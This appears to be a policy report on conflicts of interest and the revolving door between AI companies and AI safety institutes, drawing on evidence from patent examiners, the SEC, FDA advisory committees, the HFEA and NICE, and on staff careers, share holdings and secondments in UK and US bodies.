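The two sets of results may be compatible, because an official can do careful work in general and still make exceptions for a likely employer. deHaan and colleagues measured how tough SEC lawyers were across their cases, while Tabakovic and Wollmann measured how patent examiners treated the firms that later hired them. The patents that departing examiners granted to everyone else were, if anything, slightly better than their colleagues', with 6–9% more citations. Exceptions may also be harder to make at the SEC, where a team of lawyers usually handles a case and the result appears in public court records. A patent examiner decides almost alone, and supervisors mostly approve the decision with little scrutiny.

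For institutes that recruit from the companies they test, the more relevant evidence is about staff who join a regulator from the other side. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had previously worked at private law firms and those who had not. That is mildly reassuring, but the comparison covers only 195 lawyer-case pairings, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), they argue instead that the movement of SEC division heads may expose the agency to cultural biases. A sample of trial lawyers would not reveal those biases, because division heads influence which cases the trial lawyers get.

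### Advisers with drug-company money

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve new drugs. It doesn't have to follow their advice, but *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that 88% of its actions between 2010 and 2021 matched the committees' votes. Many of the experts have worked for drug companies as consultants or paid speakers, or own shares in them.

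*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Two earlier studies had found no statistically significant link between members' financial ties and their votes, according to *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (Milbank Quarterly, 2014). Pham-Kanter had far more votes, enough to separate members with ties only to the sponsor (the company seeking approval) from members who also had ties to its competitors.

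The results are odds ratios, meaning the odds that a member with ties votes for the sponsor divided by the odds for a member with no ties. The last column converts them into probabilities, assuming that a member with no ties is equally likely to vote either way.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Chance of a vote for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | 50% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 60% |
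| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 54% |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 83% |

The odds ratios of 1.49 for members with exclusive ties and 1.16 for members with ties to several companies are weak evidence of a real difference between the two groups. The second figure (p = 0.48) is compatible with no bias, and also with a bias as large as the one among members with exclusive ties. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that chance could easily account for the gap. A difference is still plausible, because a cardiologist who advises one manufacturer has a reason to want its drug approved, whereas one who advises four may gain nothing overall from helping one of them beat the others.

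The figure for advisory boards is striking, but the companies' money may not have changed anyone's vote, since companies presumably invite specialists who already think well of their drugs. The study can't separate this selection from the effect of the money, and it doesn't show which votes were mistaken.

*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) found less cause for concern. Under the FDA's narrow definition, conflicts had a consistent but weak link with votes for approval. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval. After Congress passed a law that in effect kept members with conflicts off the committees, the members' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval went up. Other changes over the same period, such as in the drugs under review, could explain these results. Still, the fall in expertise is plausible,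 since the specialists a company most wants to pay may be the ones who know most about the disease. Kyle and Camara raise the same possibility in *Experts and Financial Ties*.

In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand review 18 studies and call the evidence on members' votes mixed, which seems fair. The evidence on public speakers at the meetings is much more consistent. Speakers who disclosed financial conflicts had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. In a later set of 161 meetings, held between 2015 and 2023, 43% of public speakers reported a conflict, according to Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory*. Companies may well seek out patients whom a drug has helped, so although those patients may be sincere, the open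 session is a badly skewed sample of public opinion.

### Seats for people outside the profession

Most FDA drug advisory committees are supposed to include a voting consumer representative. The FDA expects this person to question companies from a consumer's point of view and to keep in touch with consumer groups. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) reports that committees usually have about 11 members. One lay vote therefore settles the result only when the other members divide evenly. The paper also describes a change in 2007 from voting aloud to voting simultaneously. This probably helped lay members, who no longer had to announce a dissenting vote after hearing several professors agree.

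Consumer representatives may have industry ties too. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, checked the ties of consumer and patient representatives at 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at about 11% the group's donors included the sponsor of the drug under review. Consumer representatives on the nervous-system committee had a drug-company tie at 89% of meetings. These figures are probably underestimates, because the researchers counted a group as having no drug-company donors whenever they couldn't find its donor list. Public-interest groups quoted in Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Consumer Reps Often Fail To Represent Consumer Interests* complain that many consumer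 seats are vacant or go to people with ties to universities, industry or patient groups.

It is still unknown whether consumer representatives change decisions. Kanter and Mankowitz leave the question open, but note that at least 60% of votes are not unanimous, so a lay vote could sometimes be decisive. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* did not separate lay votes from expert ones. The committees also matter less now. In Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025), a researcher said that the committees had met less often over the past decade and that the current administration had cancelled nearly all of their meetings.

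Britain's fertility regulator gives lay people a much stronger position. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licenses fertility clinics and research on embryos. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, its chair and deputy chair must never have been doctors, worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, or taken part in decisions to fund research on them. A clinic director therefore can't retire and then become chair. People from those professional groups must fill at least a third of the other seats, but fewer than half.

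The Act shows that Parliament can write such a limit into law and that a technical regulator can operate under it for decades. The effect of the lay majority is much harder to measure, because the Authority has had one since it began work in 1991 and there is no earlier period to compare. It is also hard to tell whether a lay member who votes with the doctors was persuaded by them or simply deferred to them.

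The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments are worth their cost. Lay members sit on its appraisal committees and take part in their decisions, as *It's not evidence, it's insight* explains. In 2002, NICE also set up a Citizens Council, chosen to be representative of the British public. NICE consulted the Council on moral questions rather than on individual drugs, having acknowledged that its own experts had "no particular legitimacy to determine the social values" of the people the health service treats.

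The Council had a traceable influence on policy. *NICE and Fair?* describes how the Council's discussions helped NICE write 13 principles, which the board adopted in 2005 to guide the appraisal committees. The principles' effect on which treatments patients received is less clear. *Extending life for people with a terminal illness* observes that NICE's recommendations still seemed to depend mainly on the cost of each additional year of healthy life. Nobody knows how the committees would have decided without the Council, because all of them worked from the same principles.

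The Council had apparently stopped meeting by 2015. *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* found no evidence of a later meeting and describes a general weakening of NICE's interest in social values. *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles of the UK's National Institute* reports that, after 2008, NICE gave its committees increasingly specific rules, including ones that favoured treatments for terminally ill people and for rare diseases. The most likely reason the meetings stopped is that NICE had less use for the Council's answers, since a committee with a rule to apply has less need of a general principle. This is an inference from the timing, not a reason NICE gave.

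NICE later resumed consulting the public, but on particular questions rather than through a standing body. *Focusing On What Matters Most* (Murray and Shah, 2025) describes a 2023 dialogue in which 55 people discussed, over five workshops, how NICE should choose its topics. Consulting this way is cheaper and more flexible, but NICE decides when to ask the public and what to ask.

### How far the findings apply to AI institutes

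A patent examiner can apply to hundreds of law firms, but a specialist in testing frontier models has only a handful of developers to choose from. Examiners favoured even firms that only might have hired them, so the concern at an AI safety institute would extend to almost every company it tests. A tester with friends and job prospects at three rival developers may have little reason to favour one over another. But all three might want the institute to advise ministers against binding rules, and on that question the ties would reinforce each other. Pham-Kanter's results don't cover that situation, because drug committees mostly vote on one company's product at a time.

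The pay gap is also much larger in AI than in patents. Patent examiners typically earn between $75,000 and $104,000 after two years, and newly hired patent attorneys can earn up to $160,000. An AI developer can offer a tester many times an institute's salary. A larger gap gives officials a stronger reason to please potential employers, but it doesn't show whether those employers would prefer leniency or rigour.

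Rigorous red-teaming probably improves a tester's job prospects in industry. A tester who breaks through a chatbot's safeguards has shown a skill that its developer needs, much as an SEC lawyer shows useful skill to future employers by winning high damages. A manager deciding whether to publish an embarrassing result has a different incentive. SEC lawyers can sue a company that refuses to cooperate, but an institute that relies on voluntary testing could lose access to the company's next model. Even a manager with no interest in a job there would have a reason to be lenient.

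Most institutes also make no licensing decisions, so researchers can't count anything equivalent to granted patents. Credit-rating analysts may be a closer comparison, because they publish judgements about companies without licensing them. Research that Tabakovic and Wollmann cite found that analysts gave higher ratings to companies they later joined, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. A bias that small would be undetectable at an AI institute. Even if testers were as lenient as the patent examiners and each model either passed or failed, this would change the results for only about three of the roughly 30 models the British institute has tested, which no statistical method could distinguish from chance.

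The trade-off between independence and expertise is probably stronger in AI than in medicine. American drug committees lost expertise when they excluded people with conflicts of interest, although they could recruit from every medical school in the country. An AI institute that excluded everyone with company ties from its technical staff would have a much smaller group to choose from. The fertility regulator's rule avoids this problem because it applies to the board but not to the inspectors and scientists. A similar rule for the UK institute would probably have disqualified its present chair, who invested in AI companies.

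The lack of licensing powers is less of an obstacle to a citizens' council. NICE's Council never approved drugs; it influenced decisions through principles that the appraisal committees were supposed to follow. An AI institute could ask a similar group which harms deserve the most testing and publish its reasons whenever it didn't follow the group's answer. If ministers wanted the group to last longer than NICE's did, they would need to make consulting it a legal duty, just as Parliament put the fertility regulator's lay majority in law.

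## Where staff and leaders come from and where they go

All three directors of the UK institute came from government, while people from AI companies have held two of its main technical posts. The founding director, Oliver Ilott, had been a senior official in the prime minister's private office, according to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Adam Beaumont followed from GCHQ in 2025. His appointment would probably strengthen the institute's links with the intelligence agencies, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

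Henry de Zoete, the current director, has a more political background. He advised the Conservative education secretary Michael Gove and was digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Britain to leave the EU (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). He also founded a technology start-up. After leaving Downing Street in July 2024, he became a visiting fellow at the Oxford Martin School, then returned to government in March 2026 as a part-time adviser.

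The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, joined from Google DeepMind and had previously worked at OpenAI. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024) announced his arrival and that of an Oxford professor. Jade Leung co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and worked there until 2020, according to BusinessCloud. She then led the governance team at OpenAI before joining the institute.

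The first director of the American institute, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House and later joined Anthropic. Its first head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had run a team at OpenAI before founding the non-profit Alignment Research Center, as the U.S. Department of Commerce noted when it appointed him. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has since put him on its board. Chris Fall, who led the American centre in 2026, had spent nearly four years at MITRE, a technical research non-profit, and had held science posts in the first Trump administration, MeriTalk reports.

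| Post | Holder | Came from | Went to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK chair, since 2023 | Ian Hogarth | Technology investment | In post | The New York Times |
| UK director, 2023–25 | Oliver Ilott | Prime minister's office | DSIT, as interim director general for AI | Transformer |
| UK interim director, 2025–26 | Adam Beaumont | GCHQ | GCHQ | UKTN |
| UK director, since August 2026 | Henry de Zoete | DSIT, as a part-time adviser | In post | Trendall; UKTN |
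| UK chief technology officer, until September 2026 | Jade Leung | OpenAI | Vice-chair of the institute; part-time fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution | Cabinet Office |
| UK chief scientist | Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | In post in June 2026 | AI Security Institute |
| UK research director | Chris Summerfield | University of Oxford | In post in June 2026 | AI Security Institute |
| UK chief strategy officer, since August 2026 | Nate Burnikell | Civil service | In post | UKTN |
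| US director, 2024–25 | Elizabeth Kelly | White House | Anthropic | Commerce Department; Anthropic |
| US head of AI safety, from 2024 | Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center | OpenAI Foundation board | U.S. Department of Commerce; OpenAI Foundation |
| US director, April 2026 | Collin Burns | Anthropic | Not known | MeriTalk |
| US director, April–July 2026 | Chris Fall | MITRE | Not known | MeriTalk; Axios |
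| US acting director, since July 2026 | Arvind Raman | Purdue University, then NIST | In post, and also director of NIST | Axios |
| EU AI Office head, from 2024 | Lucilla Sioli | European Commission | In post in 2025 | European Commission |

Only three of these 14 people came directly from an AI company, and one of them, Burns, lasted only days. That count leaves out Christiano's time at OpenAI and Hogarth's investments. Six of the 14 came from government jobs. At least three of the British leaders have links to the University of Oxford, where Summerfield was a professor, de Zoete a visiting fellow, and Leung a student.

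The list represents the population poorly. None of the 14 people on it, including the chair and vice-chair, came to the job from a consumer group, a trade union or a charity for people AI might harm.

Careers also show who had the opportunity to influence whom. From August 2025 until September 2026, Leung was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and the institute's chief technology officer. Markson (2025) reports in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* that she split her time between the two roles. She could hardly have given the prime minister an independent opinion of the institute's work. The Cabinet Office says that a new adviser will take over the advisory role, but its announcement did not name a new chief technology officer.

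It is much harder to tell from people's careers how they make decisions. While Leung was chief technology officer, the institute's red team broke through the safeguards on her former employer's newest chatbot. The New York Times reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including those of Anthropic, in which its chair had invested, and Google, where its chief scientist had worked. This is decent evidence that personal ties have not stopped the testers from looking for faults. But a company gains from hearing privately about a fault it can fix, so this is weaker evidence about decisions that could cost the company money, such as publishing an embarrassing result.

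Christiano's new position ties him to OpenAI more directly than a former job would. He joins the OpenAI Foundation's safety and security committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI, and will be a non-voting observer on the company's board. The Foundation described him in the present tense as working at the US centre. If he keeps both roles, he will help govern a company whose models his government employer tests. The committee is responsible for safety, not profit, but an official who sat on it would still find it awkward to report that OpenAI's safety practices were poor.

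### The rest of the staff

No published official data, freedom of information response or independent study appears to count all the UK AI Security Institute's staff by former employer. The institute says its "100+ technical staff" have experience from leading laboratories in industry, universities and non-profits. On its home page, it mentions ["senior alumni"](#) from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

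The AI Security Institute presumably chose those names because they attract applicants, and it would have less reason to mention a statistician from a small university.

The leaders' backgrounds also don't show what share of the technical staff came from industry. Two of the three British technical leaders in the table came from AI companies. Suppose the institute has 100 technical staff, including these three. The overall share from AI companies would be about 12% if 10% of the other 97 came from them, and about 51% if half did.

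Press coverage can also exaggerate how many staff come from the companies. A photo caption in The New York Times describes the institute as "staffed by alumni from OpenAI and Google", although according to the article, employees come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old who leads the red team, came from Harvard rather than OpenAI and chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

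Counting staff through their LinkedIn pages would probably miss many of the people from the security services. Transformer observes that Beaumont, like many who have worked in intelligence, has little online presence. The institute could solve this problem by publishing anonymous totals. The most useful totals would cover all of each person's employers in the past five years and separate the people who choose what to test and publish from those who run the tests. They would also need to include staff on secondment and show where leavers went.

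Percentages would mean less at the US centre, which is so small that one resignation could change a company's share by several percentage points. In its December 2025 recruitment notice, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, NIST sought software engineers, AI researchers, specialists in cyberattacks and biosecurity, and experts in measurement. The centre has offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco. The San Francisco office makes it easier to hire engineers and meet developers, but it also makes testers and company staff more likely to know each other socially, which is one of the routes to cultural capture that Kwak described.

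### Pay and reasons for joining

The UK institute pays its technical staff well above normal civil service rates. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an open advert for the red team, lists salaries from £65,000 to £145,000. At the highest grade, the salary consists of £74,605 in basic pay and a "technical allowance" of £70,395. The institute also contributes 28.97% of basic pay to a pension, or about £21,600 a year at that grade.

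Many of the staff still turned down much higher pay from AI companies. Even a $2 million package would be about ten times the institute's top salary. The New York Times gives no figures for less sought-after staff, and the gap is probably much smaller for a junior engineer.

A pay gap that large affects who applies. People who accept a tenth of what they could earn must want something else from the job. Some want to reduce the dangers of AI, and others may hope a few years in government will improve their career prospects. Some staff told the newspaper that they were doing a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave.

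Irving's *Why I joined AISI* gives the fullest account of a move from a company to an institute. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that market forces constantly pushed companies to choose speed over caution. He believed governments could help companies coordinate on safer choices, and that few senior researchers were working on that. He was also uneasy that safety research inside a company speeds up AI development as well as making it safer. He consulted many people before moving, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice.

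Irving wrote this to persuade other researchers to apply, so it isn't neutral, but his reasons are plausible and count against the idea that he joined to protect DeepMind. They fit better with the possibility that a circle of safety researchers strongly influences the institute. If nearly everyone a recruit consults already agrees that AI is advancing too fast for safety research to keep up, the institute may rarely hire anyone who doubts it. Many members of the public may share that worry, but we can't tell from recruits' motives.

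### Ian Hogarth's shares

When Hogarth became chair of the taskforce in June 2023, he owned stakes in several companies it might have to deal with. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) lists four that fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Stability AI (which makes image generators), Conjecture and Lakera. He agreed with the department's most senior official to give up his interest in all four.

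Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, another AI company, although the department had not considered it a conflict. The sale price was the value of the shares in June 2023, when he took the job. At the market price on the day of sale, he could have profited from a rise that his own public statements had helped to cause. He kept his shares in Stability AI but arranged to receive no personal gain from them.

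Hogarth probably gave up a very large sum, because Anthropic's valuation has risen so much since then. An early investor's stake would have grown less than the valuation, though, because the company has issued new shares. Hogarth told The New York Times that the choice was not trivial for someone with a mortgage.

The agreement also requires him to stand aside from purchasing decisions that involve companies in which he has a financial interest, and forbids him to pass on confidential information from the institute. He remains a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, but takes no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's scope. He may still hold a small, passive interest in such companies through an investment fund.

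Outsiders have few ways to check these arrangements. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology first published its register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024), in October 2024, 16 months after he took the job. The register leaves out other investments he declared because the department decided they were outside the institute's scope. So the public has to trust officials to judge which companies are relevant, a hard judgement when so many companies use AI.

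Selling his shares removed most of Hogarth's financial reason to favour Anthropic, but it could not remove any friendships with its founders or any admiration for the company that had led him to invest. The conflict-of-interest rules don't cover those, and it is hard to see how they could.

### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

Burns apparently lost the job of leading the US centre because of his tie to Anthropic. He had worked at OpenAI and had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024. The Commerce Department chose him to lead the centre in April 2026 and replaced him with Fall within days.

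Accounts of what happened to Burns differ. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) quotes a department official as saying that the department had decided to "move in a different direction", and cites sources who said it had picked Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote that Burns was removed four days into the job (Khanna, 2026).

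Anthropic was in a legal battle with the administration at the time. It had told the Pentagon that the military could not use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary had declared the company a risk to the supply chain. This dispute makes the reported explanation believable, although the department has not confirmed it.

The Burns case looks more like hostility to one company than a general effort to keep industry at a distance. The administration could reasonably have objected that Burns had just left Anthropic and would be in charge of testing its models and those of its competitors. If he had recused himself from every decision about Anthropic, the centre's director would have had no say over one of the most important developers. But if that had been the administration's concern, it should have applied equally to people from other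 companies, and Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, kept working at the centre under the same administration. The comparison is imperfect because Christiano's job was less senior and his time at OpenAI was further in the past.

Fall had no recent job at an AI developer, but he stayed only three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason for his resignation in July, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. An official told Axios that the appointment was "always intended to be temporary". The department had not mentioned this in April, when its spokesman told Mitchell that Fall would be the centre's next director and praised his scientific leadership. Khanna cites press reports that the White House had forced out both men.

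The department said in July that it expected to announce a new director within weeks. In November, ABC News reported that the post was still unfilled and that the centre had lost other staff. Raman, the acting director, came from a university, so he has no obvious loyalty to a developer. But he also runs another large agency, so the centre may depend more on what companies tell it.

### Matt Clifford

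Matt Clifford has moved between government and the private sector several times. He represented the prime minister at the 2023 AI safety summit and afterwards told a House of Commons committee that he was going "back to private sector life". He returned to advise Keir Starmer, then prime minister, on AI until July 2025. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* credits him with building the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute.

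For four years Clifford also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science, including AI. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) lists him as vice-chair of the institute's external advisory board. That entry may be out of date, since it still lists the advisory job he had left five months earlier.

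Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to work for Anthropic, according to a letter from the minister responsible for ARIA (McDonald, 2026). In August they agreed that he could remain ARIA's chair but would have to stand aside from decisions that might benefit Anthropic. Safeguards would also prevent the company from exploiting what he learned at ARIA. His new job, leading Anthropic's dealings with governments outside North America, became public on 2 September.

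Two days later, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal. Clifford resigned from ARIA on 6 September, saying he did not want the new role to distract from its work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out.

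Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. For those two months the department banned new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic and required ARIA to report every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. ARIA already paid Anthropic for a commercial licence, so Clifford was chairing ARIA while working for one of its suppliers. Anthropic said ARIA's executives handled those dealings without him.

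Nobody has accused Clifford of doing anything improper. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* reports that he explained his move to Anthropic by saying that decisions about AI "shouldn't be made by any one actor" and that the company took this seriously. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's sovereign AI* compares him to Dean Ball, who advised the US administration on AI policy before joining OpenAI, and argues that people who make such moves can't expect others to treat them as independent.

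The safeguards also began late, in August, after Clifford had decided to take the job. The research on patent examiners suggests that officials may favour a future employer well before they leave, and later recusal or resignation cannot prevent that. McDonald defended the safeguards but asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's process. The letter did not say what sort of conflict would be too serious for recusal.

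### Company jobs after government

The UK lets former ministers and officials join AI companies but can set conditions. For two years after leaving, ministers and the most senior officials must seek advice before accepting an outside job. Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) gave this advice. It could recommend a waiting period or a ban on lobbying but could not enforce either. Other bodies have since taken over its work.

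ACOBA reviewed the appointments of two people from Sunak's Downing Street before they joined Anthropic. In *Advice Letter Liam Booth Smith External Affairs Anthropic*, the committee considered whether Booth-Smith, Sunak's former chief of staff, had information that would give the company an unfair advantage. It saw less risk because more than 11 months had passed, the government had changed, and DSIT rather than Downing Street was responsible for AI policy.

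Sunak, who had created the institute, became a senior adviser to Anthropic 14 months after leaving office. In its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, ACOBA accepted that much of what he knew was probably out of date, but added that this was hard to demonstrate for everything a prime minister sees. It gave weight to his assurance that he would not advise on specific UK policies.

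AI changes quickly, so the committee was probably right that technical secrets would have lost most of their value after a year. Knowing which officials matter and how they make decisions stays useful for longer. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy made a related point about Clifford, according to The Next Web. He said that a company that hires someone with detailed knowledge of AI policy may weaken the government's position when the government later argues for caution.

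American law lets an official join a company that the centre tests. However, section 207 of the federal criminal code permanently bars former officials from representing an employer to the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, in which they were personally and substantially involved. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. The EU's staff regulations require officials to notify their institution of any new job they take within two years of leaving, and the institution can forbid a job that conflicts with its interests. Senior EU officials normally may not lobby their former colleagues for 12 months after leaving.

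These rules mostly cover lobbying and confidential information. A red-teamer who leaves government to test chatbots at OpenAI may never lobby or disclose anything confidential, but the hope of getting that job could have affected how they treated OpenAI while in government. An institute could require technical staff to wait a year after leaving before joining any company they had tested. But AI skills go out of date quickly, and people who already earn a fraction of a company salary might not accept a year out of work as well. To keep recruiting, the institute would probably have to pay former staff for that year.

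## Secondments and staff paid by outside organisations

A person who leaves an AI company for an institute normally resigns first, while someone on secondment keeps their company job and later returns to it. Limits on which jobs officials can take after leaving government therefore do little in the case of secondments.

How much this matters depends on the employer. A company that lends an engineer may hope to sell AI to the government, while a think tank that lends a policy adviser has proposals to promote and donors to keep happy. A fellow whose salary comes from a philanthropist may have no tie to a company, although the philanthropist has chosen what sort of person to fund. A think-tank placement in a ministry is therefore poor evidence that companies have people inside an AI safety institute.

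### British secondment rules

The fellowship that DSIT advertised in spring 2026 is a fairly typical British secondment. Fellows work part-time in a policy team for 12 months. The department refunds their employer for their time, up to the pay of an equivalent civil servant, so a company that pays more subsidises the placement. While in government, fellows must follow the Civil Service Code, which requires honesty, integrity, objectivity and impartiality.

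Under the Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* (2018), departments can arrange secondments of up to two years without open competition. The commission must approve longer secondments and any at senior grades or on high salaries, even if the home employer pays everything. The salary threshold was £88,000 in 2018. Applicants to a similar scheme for digital specialists must now state whether they earn more than £97,000, according to Government Digital and Data's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2026). This is probably because secondments above that salary need the commission's approval.

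Secondees must declare relevant interests before they start, including shares, other paid work, past jobs and close personal relationships. The government's guidance, *Declaration and management of outside interests in the Civil Service*, requires departments to remove any actual conflict, for instance by changing the person's duties or keeping them out of a decision. Closer supervision can be enough for a conflict that is only potential or apparent. A secondee from an AI company seems to have an actual conflict whenever a decision could affect that company. But secondees have to work out for themselves which interests might be relevant, and their line manager usually decides what to do about them. The guidance requires departments to publish the outside jobs of senior civil servants only, so a mid-level secondee need not appear on any public register.

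Neither set of rules lists papers that a secondee may not read. Access depends on background checks, the host team's work and any conditions the manager sets, and it can be considerable. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, advertised the 2025 fellowships in *DSIT opportunities* as "rare access to government decision-making". DSIT told employers that their staff would come back with a better understanding of "how to feed into policy work effectively", which is much the same knowledge that companies pay lobbyists for.

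Applicants in 2026 also had to be affiliated with one of nine partner organisations. Eight were learned societies or professional bodies, such as the Royal Society and the British Computer Society, and the other was techUK. An expert from a consumer charity could apply only if they also had such an affiliation, for example as a fellow of the Royal Society. The fellowship was part of a broader exchange programme, which DSIT said in 2025 was also open to people from civil society organisations. Even so, the partners' members were the most likely to hear about the fellowship places.

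### Placements in the department responsible for AI

In March 2026, openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reported that staff from the Tony Blair Institute, the Ellison Institute of Technology in Oxford and the British AI company Faculty had worked in DSIT, then the AI Security Institute's parent department. Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software and cloud computing company Oracle, founded the Ellison Institute and is the biggest donor to the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank and consultancy.

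The most unusual case was Laura Gilbert, who until January 2025 ran the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a government team that builds AI tools for public services. According to openDemocracy, the Tony Blair Institute hired her and immediately sent her back to her old job. Gilbert told openDemocracy that she had returned briefly to support the "smooth transition" of her team into DSIT and hand over to an interim replacement. The Tony Blair Institute also said she had agreed to help oversee the transfer. The Ellison Institute did not respond.

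It is unclear which organisation lent Gilbert. She described the placement as a secondment from the Ellison Institute, and OpenUK's *Dr Laura Gilbert* also gives that institute as her employer, with one day a week on secondment at the Tony Blair Institute and another at DSIT. openDemocracy reports that she left the department after four months, but the Ellison Institute of Technology's *Dr Laura Gilbert* lists her as an adviser to DSIT. She may have kept a smaller role, or the page may be out of date.

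openDemocracy called the arrangement a potential loophole in the rules that stop former officials from lobbying their old colleagues. Under the Cabinet Office's *Business appointment rules for Crown servants*, officials have to apply before they take an outside job, for one or two years after leaving, depending on their grade. A secondment back into government puts the new employer's staff in daily contact with those colleagues, with the department's consent. Wanting a proper handover is reasonable, but the department could have kept Gilbert on its own payroll until she had finished it.

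The Tony Blair Institute also paid for one of its senior policy advisers, Tom Westgarth, to work in DSIT for 11 months from November 2024. His influence is hard to judge. Shone (2026) opens the openDemocracy article *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* by saying that Westgarth claimed a key role in drafting the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's main plan for AI. But the passage Shone quotes from Westgarth's LinkedIn page is about advising on "delivering" the plan, which the government published two months after Westgarth arrived. Delivering a plan can involve important choices, but it is different from drafting one. The Tony Blair Institute replied that the secondment was public knowledge and that Westgarth had announced it at the time.

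Of the three sets of placements, only Faculty's came from a company that sells AI. During the 2024 election campaign, Faculty lent an employee to Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, for one day a week over two months. Labour declared this as a donation worth £36,000, which openDemocracy calculated was about £600 an hour. Kyle became the minister in charge of DSIT, and that October Faculty sent the department a mid-level employee for four months. openDemocracy could not establish whether this was the same person. The government declined to answer questions about the employee's work, and Faculty did not comment.

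openDemocracy adds that Faculty has since won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million. These came from the education and housing departments, not DSIT, and nobody has shown that the secondment helped. It does show why the public might want to know what the employee did.

A government spokesperson made "no apologies" for bringing in expertise from universities and industry. The spokesperson said that the government championed the whole sector rather than individual companies, and that secondees were subject to the usual propriety rules. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, saw the placements as part of a wider policy of inviting large technology companies into the economy on their own terms. Both may be right. The placements show that outside organisations had access to government, but not what any secondee changed.

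### What departments disclose

In 2025, several public bodies received identical freedom of information requests asking how many secondees they had taken from technology and AI companies since 5 July 2024, the day Labour took office. The Serious Fraud Office replied that it had taken none, as did the National Archives in *Secondments from AI & Tech Companies*. In *IC-384708-Z6P6* (2025), the data protection regulator, the ICO, gave only the outcome "Information not held", which could mean that it had no such secondees or no record of them.

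A broader request, for secondees from any organisation, got more varied answers. The National Archives had taken two, both from government bodies. The SFO held the data but refused to release it because it was personal. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) had taken three, from the National Health Service, New Zealand's statistics agency and the Ellison Institute, according to ONS's *FOI reference*. Two were not on its payroll, but the answer doesn't show which two, so either ONS or the Ellison Institute could have paid the Ellison secondee. The narrower request might have missed this person because the Ellison Institute is a research organisation.

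The Treasury has become less open. In November, Ramsay (2026) reported in *Treasury hiding which businesses are placing staff inside it* that the Treasury had confirmed 41 secondments in and 33 out over a year but refused to name the organisations, again saying the details were personal data. A year earlier it had named them, and every inward secondee from outside government had come from a financial or professional services company. A company's name alone would rarely identify the employee it had lent, so the earlier practice seems more reasonable. Ramsay has appealed against the refusal.

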